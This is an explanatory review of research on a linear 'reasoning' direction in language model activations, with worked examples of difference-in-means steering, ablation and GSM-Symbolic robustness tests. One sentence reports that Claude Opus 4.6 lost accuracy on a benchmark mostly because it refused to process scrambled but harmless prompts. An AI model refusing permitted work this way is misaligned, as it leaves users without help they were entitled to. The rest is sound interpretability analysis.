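# Linear reasoning directions in language models, and whether steering them favours reasoning over recall

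## What do reasoning, recall and a linear direction mean here?

A linear reasoning direction is a vector in a language model's internal state that separates questions that need reasoning from questions that need recall. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, look for such vectors by comparing the numbers a model computes on each kind of question. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported one for each of the eight open models they studied, and called it a linear reasoning feature, or LiReF. They also reported that pushing a model's internal state along this vector raised its scores on most of the reasoning tests they tried.

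Suppose a language model is asked how long a cook needs to peel and sauté 90 shrimps if she peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes. Peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing three batches takes 30, so the answer is 45 minutes. The model gets this right, but goes wrong when the cook peels 8 a minute, sautés 40 in 12 minutes and has 120 shrimps, although the same steps give the answer, 51 minutes. The model may have met the first problem during training and reproduced the answer. If so, Hong and colleagues think an experimenter could push it into calculating by intervening inside it, without retraining it. Their evidence rests on a few ideas about how these models work.

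### Activations and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the study. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers of the token itself. Both parts add their output to what is already there. For a token x at layer l:

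hₗ(x) = hₗ₋₁(x) + aₗ(x) + mₗ(x)

Here a is the attention output, m is the MLP output, and h is the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the value of h for one token at one layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare the stream to a shared memory because layers add to it without erasing what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Hong and colleagues record activations at the last token of the question, just before the model produces the first token of its answer.

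An activation in a model of this size is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests thinking of each meaningful direction in that space as a slider for some property, such as "this is about Michael Jordan". The layers set the slider's position as the token passes through them. A direction need not line up with any single neuron.

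The projection of an activation on a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To steer the model, an experimenter adds a multiple of the direction, α, to the activation while the model runs. With α = 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and the projection rises from 2 to 5. A negative α lowers the projection. Ablation removes the part of the original activation that lies along the direction, leaving (0.8, −0.6) and a projection of zero. Neither steering nor ablation changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

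Reading a direction and pushing along it test different things. To read one, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as Sawant and Krejčí point out, it does not show how the model uses that information, and the model may not use it at all in its answer. Pushing, or steering, tests whether the direction affects behaviour. However, adding almost any large vector disturbs a model, which can shift test scores for reasons unrelated to the property. Researchers usually check for this with a random-direction control, in which they repeat the procedure with random vectors of the same length. If those work as well, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction. Hong and colleagues report no such control.

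This work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. Before Hong and colleagues' work, Marks and Tegmark had found a direction for truth in 2023, and Arditi's group had traced refusal, a model's declining of a request, to a single direction in 2024. It is less obvious that reasoning should have a single direction, because it is a process with many steps, whereas truth is a property of a statement and refusal is a choice between two kinds of reply. The weakest claim about such a direction is that it merely sorts questions by type, and a stronger one is that it influences answers as one factor among several. Hong and colleagues make something close to the strongest claim, that a single direction controls the balance between reasoning and memorisation, and that a model with the feature inactive stays in a "memorization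 mode".

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

What counts as a push towards reasoning depends partly on the model. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests in conversation. A reasoning-trained model has been trained further still to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Some models let the user turn this behaviour on and off, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a model family with such a "Thinking Mode".

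Writing out steps can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on arithmetic, counting an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal one. For division, the figures were 6.6% and 91.4%. So a model can fail at a calculation because it lacks the room to work it out, and a vector that only made a model write more steps could raise its scores considerably.

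Hong and colleagues studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and OLMo 2 7B, and their main steering results come from the base versions. None of the eight models is reasoning-trained, so the study doesn't show whether their direction would help a model that reasons at length in writing.

### Four things that go by the name of memory

Reasoning has a fairly stable definition in this literature. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes logical reasoning as a process in which an agent takes logical steps towards a novel goal. Novelty matters most in this definition because it rules out a model that repeats steps it has already seen. Researchers use the word "memory" much less consistently, for at least four things.

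| Sense | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | The model names Paris as the capital of France | Ask questions that a single fact answers |
| Reproducing text verbatim | The model writes out a passage from its training data word for word | Compare its output with the training text |
| Counterfactual memorisation | The model's answer depends on one particular training example | Compare it with a model whose training left the example out |
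| Failing on altered problems | The model solves the shrimp problem for 90 shrimps and fails for 120 | Change names or numbers and keep the steps |

A model can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting another. If a model saw the capital of France in thousands of training documents, it would still give the answer had any one of them been left out, so it recalls the fact without memorising it in the counterfactual sense. Verbatim reproduction matters mostly for privacy and copyright, and is little evidence of whether a model can do arithmetic. A model may also fail on the altered shrimp problem without having seen the original, because the new numbers are harder.

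Fact recall is the mechanism that interpretability researchers can describe most concretely. Beckmann gives an idealised version for the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies the *Michael* feature to the token "Jordan". An MLP there merges the two names into one *Michael Jordan* feature, which triggers associations stored in the MLP's weights, including *plays basketball*. Another attention head carries that association to the token "plays", where the model predicts the next word. The prompt supplies the trigger but not the fact, though the model still has to combine the two names before it can look the fact up.

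In their review of the field, Hong and colleagues mention verbatim reproduction, counterfactual memorisation and failure on altered problems. They adopt the last, defining memorisation as poor generalisation from familiar problems to changed ones. Yet they use fact-recall questions to extract their direction, subtracting a model's average activation on memory questions from its average on reasoning questions. Their sample memory question asks for the capital of the USA, and the memory set includes PopQA, a collection of factual questions about named entities. Their sample reasoning question is (5+2)\*3, and the reasoning set includes GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

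The mismatch affects both recall and reasoning questions. If an experimenter swaps the USA for Peru in the question about the capital, the new question asks for a different fact. A model that gets it wrong lacks that fact, since there is no rule to generalise. This makes it hard to say what memorising the capital of the USA would mean under the adopted definition. A GSM8K problem whose answer the model picked up in training is a textbook case of memorisation by that definition, but it is in the reasoning set and shifts the reasoning average towards itself.

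As a result, the subtraction compares word problems with factual questions, but never sums the model works out with sums it recalls. The resulting direction could reflect what a question asks for and have the same value whether the model works out its answer or recalls it.

The two kinds of memory might still share machinery, since producing a remembered answer to a sum also means retrieving something from the weights. A direction found with facts might then pick up remembered sums as well. Hong and colleagues noticed that some questions from the reasoning sets fell on the memory side of their direction, and they suspected that the models had seen those questions in training. If so, shared machinery could explain the result. A direction that responds to wording could explain it equally well, if those questions happened to read like requests for facts. Hong and colleagues followed up by steering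 the models on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of altered problems that does test memory in the sense they had defined.

### How altered-question tests work

GSM8K holds more than 8,000 problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. Because it is well known, copies of its test questions can end up in models' training data, and a score may then partly measure exposure to the questions. To address this, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each a range, and wrote down the conditions that keep the problem sensible. The shrimp problem fits one of these templates, which *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. The peeling rate runs from 4 to 15 a minute, the total runs from 60 to 200, and both the peeling rate and the batch size must divide the total so that the answer is a whole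 number.

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each template, 5,000 questions in all, and arranged them as 50 parallel versions of the same 100-question test. They checked ten samples per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. A model that solves the original questions by steps that don't depend on the particular numbers should do about as well on the variants.

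In the 2024 results, scores for the 25 models varied from one version of the test to the next, with a gap of more than 12 points between the best and worst for Gemma 2 9B. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of this range. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. In a further test, Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted a clause that looked relevant but was not, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a basket were rather small, and one model's accuracy dropped by over 65%. They concluded that the models of the time were probably matching patterns from their training data and could not reason in any formal sense.

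Later work has weakened that conclusion, partly on statistical grounds. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. The drop from originals to variants was statistically significant in 8 of the 20. After they corrected for running 20 tests, it remained significant only for the small model phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. They also found that the variants contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said, and that allowing for this made the drop insignificant in 4 of the 8 cases. Arithmetic errors on larger numbers are poor evidence that a model had memorised the versions with smaller ones.

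*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, also re-examined the effect of irrelevant clauses, using a new dataset because Apple had never released the original. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all lost accuracy on the unfiltered questions, much as models had in 2024. But many of the added clauses were ambiguous, and a sensible reader might well have used them. On the 117 of 945 questions whose added clauses an audit judged truly irrelevant, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The audit is shaky, since a second auditor kept 36% of the questions while the first kept 12%, but the losses vanished with either auditor's selection.

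Other recent tests keep the numbers but change the text around them, and strong models mostly do well. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 seed problems into 4,473 tests with changes such as paraphrases, typing errors, altered layout and padding. The stronger of the four models handled changes of surface form well, but all four broke down when the prompt added conflicting instructions. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded high-school problems and found that small models lost 9 to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used a harder test, competition problems with scrambled text. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while Nemotron-7B lost 53% and an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost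 52%, mostly because it refused to process the distorted prompts, so a lower score can have causes that have little to do with memory or reasoning.

Smaller open models still do worse on altered questions. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.9% of GSM-Symbolic correctly before extra training on the logical relations within problems and 79.6% after it, and all the models tested still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Random variants may even overstate a model's ability. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the names and numbers most likely to make a given model fail, guided by how far its response differed from its own correct responses to other variants. Performance dropped by up to five times as much as with random variants, in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Many of the milder failures were arithmetic errors,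 and the reasoning itself failed only on the hardest variants.

The models in the steering study belong to this smaller group, and Długosz and colleagues report the gap without steering for three of the four base models. Llama 3 8B scored 55.0% on the 100 originals and 47.4% on the variants. Gemma 2 9B fell from 69.0% to 61.1%, while Mistral 7B v0.3 rose from 33.0% to 35.5%. Neither fall is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and each of the 100 originals is worth a full percentage point. The case for memorisation is strongest for Gemma, where Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the fall except patterns learned from training data. Even if both falls are real and due entirely to remembered answers, switching from recall to calculation would close a gap of about eight points in Llama and Gemma, and none in Mistral.

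## How do researchers find a direction for reasoning?

Researchers find a reasoning direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of questions from the average on another. This calculation is simple, but choosing the questions, token, layer and zero point takes more thought, because each choice affects what the vector represents.

### The two sets of questions

Hong and colleagues assembled both sets from existing benchmarks.

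| Benchmark | Contents | Set |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 8,500 grade-school word problems in English | Reasoning |
| MGSM | GSM8K problems translated by hand into ten other languages | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro, scores above 0.5 | College-level multiple-choice questions | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro, scores of 0.5 or below | College-level multiple-choice questions | Memory |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about named entities | Memory |
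| C-Eval, humanities part | Chinese multiple-choice exam questions | Memory |

They split only one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, each with ten options, in 14 subjects from mathematics to law. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to score every question from 0, for pure factual recall or inference from humanities knowledge, to 1, for questions that strictly require several steps of reasoning. Their instructions gave "Polarization is a property of..." as an example of a 0, since it tests a textbook fact, while putting 3, 3⅛, 3.8 and 3.18 in order scored at or near 1. The instructions also told GPT-4o to add half a point for any question containing numbers, which affects what the direction measures.

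In the published version, Hong and colleagues checked these scores against human judgement. Three of them independently scored 100 randomly chosen questions, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.880 when they sorted questions into two classes and 0.676 with five. The average human score had a rank correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o seems to apply the instructions much as a person would. The check can't show whether the instructions pick out reasoning, because the human scorers followed them too.

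Both sets contain multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and both contain Chinese, so neither answer format nor language alone can explain a difference between them.

### Subtracting the averages

Hong and colleagues take each activation from the last token of the question. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can contain information from the whole question.

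Write R for the reasoning set, M for the memory set, and |R| and |M| for the number of questions in each. The direction at layer l is

rₗ = (1/|R|) Σ hₗ(x) over x in R − (1/|M|) Σ hₗ(x) over x in M

Each layer gives its own vector, so Llama 3 8B has 32 of them. The subtraction cancels anything equally common in both sets but keeps every other difference, whether or not it has to do with reasoning. For example, if reasoning questions are longer on average and the model represents length, part of r will represent length.

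Hong and colleagues write steering with this vector as

h′ = h + αr

and ablation as

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh, where r̂ = r/‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, and r̂ is r scaled to length one. In the ablation formula, r̂ᵀh is the projection of h onto r̂, a single number. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of h that lies along r, which the formula subtracts from h. Steering uses r at its full length, so adding αr with α = 1 moves the average memory activation exactly onto the average reasoning activation.

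### A worked example, and where zero lies

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, −1) for memory questions. Then r = (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2). Its length is √8, about 2.83, so r̂ is about (0.71, 0.71).

If a question's activation is h = (1, 0), adding 0.5r = (1, 1) gives (2, 1). Ablation instead subtracts the part of h that lies along r̂. The projection of h on r̂ is 0.71, so that part is 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5), whose projection on r̂ is zero.

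Hong and colleagues read a positive projection as a sign of reasoning, a negative one as a sign of memory, and a value near zero as the boundary. In this example that reading goes wrong:

| Activation | Projection | Projection after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning average (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Midpoint between the averages (2, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| The question h (1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Memory average (1, −1) | 0 | −1.41 |

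The average memory question projects to zero, and the midpoint between the two averages projects to about 1.41. The question h has a positive projection even though it lies on the memory side of the midpoint. Researchers can fix this by centring the activations, which means subtracting the midpoint, (2, 0), from each one. The direction stays the same because both averages shift by the same vector, but zero is now halfway between their projections.

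If μ_R and μ_M are the two averages, the midpoint projects to (‖μ_R‖² − ‖μ_M‖²) / (2‖r‖). This is zero only when the averages are equally long, which isn't guaranteed in a language model. Hong and colleagues' formulas include no centring step. They find that most reasoning questions project above zero and most memory questions below it, so zero must lie somewhere between the groups in their models, though not necessarily halfway.

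The zero point also affects what ablation does. In the example, ablating the direction from the reasoning average moves it from (3, 1) to (1, −1), which is the memory average, so a typical reasoning question becomes a typical memory question. With centred activations, ablation would leave the reasoning average halfway between the two original averages. An experimenter who reports having "removed" the reasoning feature may have done either of these.

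### What the direction looks like in eight models

Hong and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to visualize their models' activations. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first two components gives a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions.

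In plots of a middle layer for each of the four base models, a straight line separates reasoning questions from memory questions. German word problems are grouped with English ones. In further plots for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, questions from different MMLU-Pro subjects also group by their reasoning label. Hong and colleagues infer that the direction captures reasoning ability rather than superficial differences in wording between the sets.

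With more dimensions than questions, some flat boundary will almost always separate two sets, even if the labels are random. A clean split in just two components, which PCA finds without using the labels, is much less likely to occur by chance. But the split shows only that the model represents the two kinds of question very differently. Any large, consistent difference between the sets would produce the same picture, and including a variety of subjects and languages rules out only those two explanations.

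They then measured the cosine similarity between each question's activation and the direction. This is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as the projection. In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly scored above zero and memory questions mostly below, especially in the middle layers.

In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, but not in OLMo 2, these similarities varied across layers in much the same way in the base and instruction-tuned versions. Hong and colleagues suggest that models develop the feature during pre-training, which produces the base model, and not during instruction tuning. That is plausible, since the base models already show it. The two versions could still have different directions, though, because two vectors can separate the sets equally well at every layer without pointing the same way. Measuring the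 angle between the base and instruction-tuned vectors would show whether they share a direction.

#### Is it a scale or a switch?

Hong and colleagues also argue that the direction works as a continuous scale between memory and reasoning. They compared the projections of MMLU-Pro questions with GPT-4o's scores, using Spearman's coefficient, which measures how well two rankings agree. The coefficient was 0.840 for Llama 3 8B and 0.752 for Mistral 7B v0.3, both base models. They conclude that questions with projections near zero probably involve both memory and reasoning.

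These correlations are less informative than they look, because the same scores helped to define the direction. MMLU-Pro questions above 0.5 went into one average and the rest into the other, so r should separate the two groups almost by construction. A direction that sorted two equal halves perfectly but ranked the questions within each half at random would already have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the scores, or higher if many scores were tied. A coefficient of 0.752 is therefore compatible with a direction that only separates the two groups. The plots are better evidence that r tracks a scale, because Hong and colleagues describe the projections as continuing to rise with the scores.

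Hong and colleagues also examined MBPP and HumanEval, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, activations for these tasks lie around the boundary between the groups. They take this as support for the scale, since earlier work describes coding as a mixture of reasoning and recall.

Programming tasks might instead land near the middle because most of what distinguishes them from word problems and trivia questions lies at right angles to r. They would then land there whatever mixture of abilities they need. In the worked example, the point (4, −2) also projects to 1.41, exactly on the boundary, although it is far from both averages. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether tasks that need neither reasoning nor recall, such as copying out a sentence, also land near the middle.

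### Probes and principal components

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls difference in means the most established way to build a steering vector. Two common alternatives are to train a probe or use a principal component, and the three methods can produce different directions.

A logistic-regression probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset, to predict which set a question came from. The weights form a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while the probe takes account of every training activation and can separate the groups better. Suppose the activations in the worked example were widely scattered along the first axis and tightly packed along the second. The second number would then predict a question's type better, so the probe's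 direction would tilt towards the second axis, while the difference in means would stay at (2, 2).

How much this matters depends on how far the groups overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods on a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the directions were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. Since the reasoning and memory sets are well separated, a probe would probably find much the same direction as Hong and colleagues did. Its offset would also set a boundary, which avoids the problem with the zero point. Hong and colleagues fitted such a boundary, but only to draw the dividing line in their plots.

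PCA is riskier, because the greatest variation in a set of activations may have nothing to do with the property of interest. It also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, since if v is a principal component, so is −v. The experimenter has to compare the average projections of the two classes and flip the vector if necessary, as *EasySteer* (2025) describes. For the reasoning direction, the first component was close to the difference in means in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, so the contrast between the two sets is the largest source of variation among these questions. Some of that is due to how the sets were chosen, since trivia questions and word problems differ in many ways.

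For steering, the case for difference in means is partly mathematical. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, asked which fixed vector v, added to negative examples, brings them closest on average to their positive partners. Let d be the difference between a positive activation and its negative partner, and d̄ the average of all such differences. The mean squared distance left after steering is

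E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. Because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, d̄ is the difference in means. Hong and colleagues' questions don't come in pairs, but drawing one at random from each set to form a pair gives the same vector.

Im and Li then tried the methods on Llama 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or seeking wealth. Difference in means did best on all seven. For refusal, it got the model to choose the target answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the probe and 64 to 66% for two versions of PCA. The probe's vector pointed in a similar direction but was too short. When the model wrote free answers, difference in means did best on four behaviours and the probe on three.

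The theorem covers only moving negative examples to where the positive ones are, which here means moving memory questions towards reasoning. Hong and colleagues mostly add the vector to reasoning questions, which are already on the positive side, and subtract it from memory questions. The theorem gives no reason to expect a benefit from this. In the worked example, adding r to the reasoning average gives (5, 3), well beyond where a typical reasoning question lies. Im and Li found that pushing examples further towards the side they were already on was often harmful. It lowered the average probability of the target answer by between 7 and 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. Hong and colleagues use much smaller pushes, with α varying in steps of 0.05, so the harm may not carry over.

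### Which token to read

Several studies from 2026 show that the choice of token from which activations are taken, which researchers used to treat as a detail of the set-up, can matter as much as the method. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) built vectors for 512 concepts. When it took activations from one fixed token for every concept, 49.3% of the concepts were steerable. Choosing the token separately at each layer, according to the model's attention, raised this to 78.2%.

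*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on Hong and colleagues' choice. The study steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards mentioning a topic, adopting a style, refusing, or talking nonsense. It kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the text used to produce the activations and the tokens at which they were read. The figures show how often the steered answer displayed the behaviour and remained readable, averaged over the three models.

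| Text the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Steering vectors worked best when taken from the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any of the behaviour, and worst when taken from answers that openly displayed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a vector is much more useful for steering when it captures what the model is about to do than when it records what the model has already done.

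Researchers tested this on 16 tasks in which the model maps one word to another, such as *big* to its opposite. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that already included the answer, *small*. The researchers also removed the part of their answer-based vectors that lay along a direction found at the last prompt token. For prompt-and-answer vectors in Gemma, this reduced success from 52.1% to 30.5%, so these vectors had apparently worked in large part because they contained some of the same signal as that direction.

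This supports reading the reasoning direction at the end of the question. But Ye and colleagues found that activations at that point also contain a lot of other information. When they removed the target instruction and examples from a prompt, leaving only the final question and the start of the reply, the last-token activation still had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the original in Gemma and 0.82 in Qwen. So they subtracted the stripped version of each prompt from the full one, which cancels the shared content. For averaged vectors in Gemma, this gave a success rate of 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples.

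Hong and colleagues' subtraction cancels much less. Subtracting a PopQA question from a GSM8K problem leaves the topic, the numbers and the length along with any reasoning, and averaging over many questions removes only the details that vary at random. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) gets a closer match by holding the question fixed. For models that take audio input, it subtracts the activation for a question from the activation for the same question followed by a short cue to think step by step. This cancels everything about the question, but the resulting direction should capture a readiness to write out steps rather than whether a question needs them.

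The last prompt token isn't the best choice for every target. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results by averaging over all tokens when the target was the language of the text, a property of every word. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues found that vectors averaged over the model's response steered better than vectors from the end of the prompt for 20 concepts, such as an apathetic tone or a habit of bringing up food.

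Ye and colleagues' explanation may reconcile these results. A model writing in a particular style has to maintain it from word to word, so activations within the answer also reflect what the model is about to do next. The same could be true of a chain of thought, where the model continues reasoning for hundreds of tokens. A direction read only at the end of the question might miss much of that reasoning. None of these studies steered towards reasoning on text questions, and Ye and colleagues tested no base models, so the findings are only indirect evidence about the reasoning direction.

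### Which layer to use

Early layers have combined little of the information in a question's words, and late layers turn the result into a choice of next token. Im and Li found that steering improved towards the middle of Llama 7B Chat, peaked around layer 13 and then declined. Within a layer, steering the residual stream generally worked better than steering the attention or MLP output. The peak in the middle layers fits the results of Hong and colleagues, whose two sets separate most clearly there. They steer at one layer per model, and describe how they tuned α but not how they picked the layer.

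Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer for steering varied from concept to concept in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so choosing a layer "somewhere in the middle" may be too crude a rule. To predict the best layer, they took 500 differences in activations between matched prompts at each layer, all at the last prompt token, and used average cosine similarity to measure how closely the differences aligned. Steering tended to work well at layers with high alignment. When they searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, they needed 8.2 trials on average to get within 5% of the best result, down from 13.7. Restricting the search noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

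The best layer to steer can differ between inputs, even for a single concept. *Where to Steer* (2026) proves this with a small artificial network that has four possible inputs. Two respond best to steering at layer 1 and two at layer 2, and steering at the wrong layer pushes the output away from the target. The example shows only that this can happen, but it means that steering with one vector at one layer could raise the average score while making some answers worse.

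Robertson and colleagues' measure of agreement also bears on whether reasoning has a single direction. For some concepts, they found that different prompts agreed on a direction for any one question, but the direction varied from question to question. Steering along the average direction tended to work less well for these concepts. The separation in Hong and colleagues' plots doesn't rule this out for reasoning. Suppose arithmetic questions differed from memory questions by (4, 0) and physics questions by (0, 4). With equal numbers of each, the average difference would be (2, 2), and both subjects would project 2.83 further along it than memory questions do. The plot would show both subjects on the same side, even though their own directions are at right angles. Computing a direction for each subject and measuring the angles between them would test this, but Hong and colleagues do not report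 doing so.

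## Does adding the direction move a model from recall to inference?

Adding the direction usually raises a model's scores on reasoning questions, but the published experiments don't establish that it does so by replacing recall with inference. Hong and colleagues found gains in 11 of 12 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark, most of them small. Their best evidence that models reach their answers differently comes from GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark of altered word problems, but that result has several other possible explanations. Other researchers who used the method found either much smaller effects or effects that fit the theory poorly.

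### Gains on six benchmarks

Hong and colleagues tested steering on the four base models, using the same six sets of questions from which they had derived the direction. At one layer, they added αr to the activation of every token in a question, with positive α for the reasoning sets and negative α for the memory sets. They tried values of α 0.05 apart on validation questions and used the best one on the test questions. The prompts included five worked examples for the multiple-choice benchmarks, eight for the word problems and none for PopQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with steering.

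| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory half | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
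| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Over the twelve reasoning results, the mean gain is about 3.9 points and the median about 1.4. The mean is higher because MMLU-Pro gained 7.7 points on average, against 2.0 for GSM8K and MGSM. The memory sets also gained 3.9 points on average, and the memory half of MMLU-Pro gained 7.8. The overall gains therefore come mostly from one multiple-choice benchmark, and its reasoning and memory halves improved under steering in opposite directions.

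The gains on GSM8K are harder to tell from chance. Its test set has 1,319 questions, so Mistral's gain of 1.1 points is about 15 extra correct answers. If steering changed one answer in ten, with improvements and losses equally likely, the net change would typically be about 11 questions, or 0.9 points, in either direction. Chance of this kind could explain the gains of 0.8 to 1.6 points in three of the models, but Llama's gain of 4.1 points, about 54 questions, is too big. Hong and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also write that they used each benchmark's own validation set, but GSM8K has only training and test sets, so it is unclear which questions they tuned on.

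Before steering, OLMo got 11.3% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, close to the 10% expected from random guessing on questions with ten options. The rise to 16.5% after steering could therefore come from a small change in how it picks an option.

The pushes were probably small. Hong and colleagues don't list the values they chose for each benchmark, but the largest in their chart for GSM-Symbolic is 0.15, or 15% of the distance between the average memory and reasoning activations. After a push of that size, a typical memory question would still be well on the memory side, at least at the steered layer. It is therefore hard to take literally their description of steering as shifting a model into a "thinking mode". A small push could still have a large effect, because it applies to every token of the question and all the later layers build on the result.

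### The GSM-Symbolic test

A higher GSM8K score could come from better inference or from recalling more answers. GSM-Symbolic is better for telling these apart, because its questions are altered and a model is unlikely to have memorized their answers.

Hong and colleagues varied α from −0.10 to 0.15 and plotted each model's accuracy on GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and the memory half of MMLU-Pro. All four models improved on both sets of word problems as α rose from zero. Below zero, GSM-Symbolic scores dropped more than GSM8K scores, which even rose slightly at −0.05. Scores on the memory questions improved steadily as α fell.

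These results are the strongest evidence in the study for a shift away from memorised answers. The improvement on GSM-Symbolic makes it unlikely that steering only helps models retrieve stored solutions. The opposite slopes for word problems and memory questions also suggest that the vector doesn't merely disturb the model, since that would tend to lower both scores. The difference between the two sets of word problems is the most interesting result, because they read almost identically and a direction that only affected how models handle wording should affect them about equally.

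Hong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from data leakage, meaning that the models saw GSM8K questions during training and answer some of them from memory. This would explain why suppressing the reasoning feature reduces performance only slightly on GSM8K, where a model can use remembered answers, and more on GSM-Symbolic, where it cannot. They conclude that data leakage may affect all four models.

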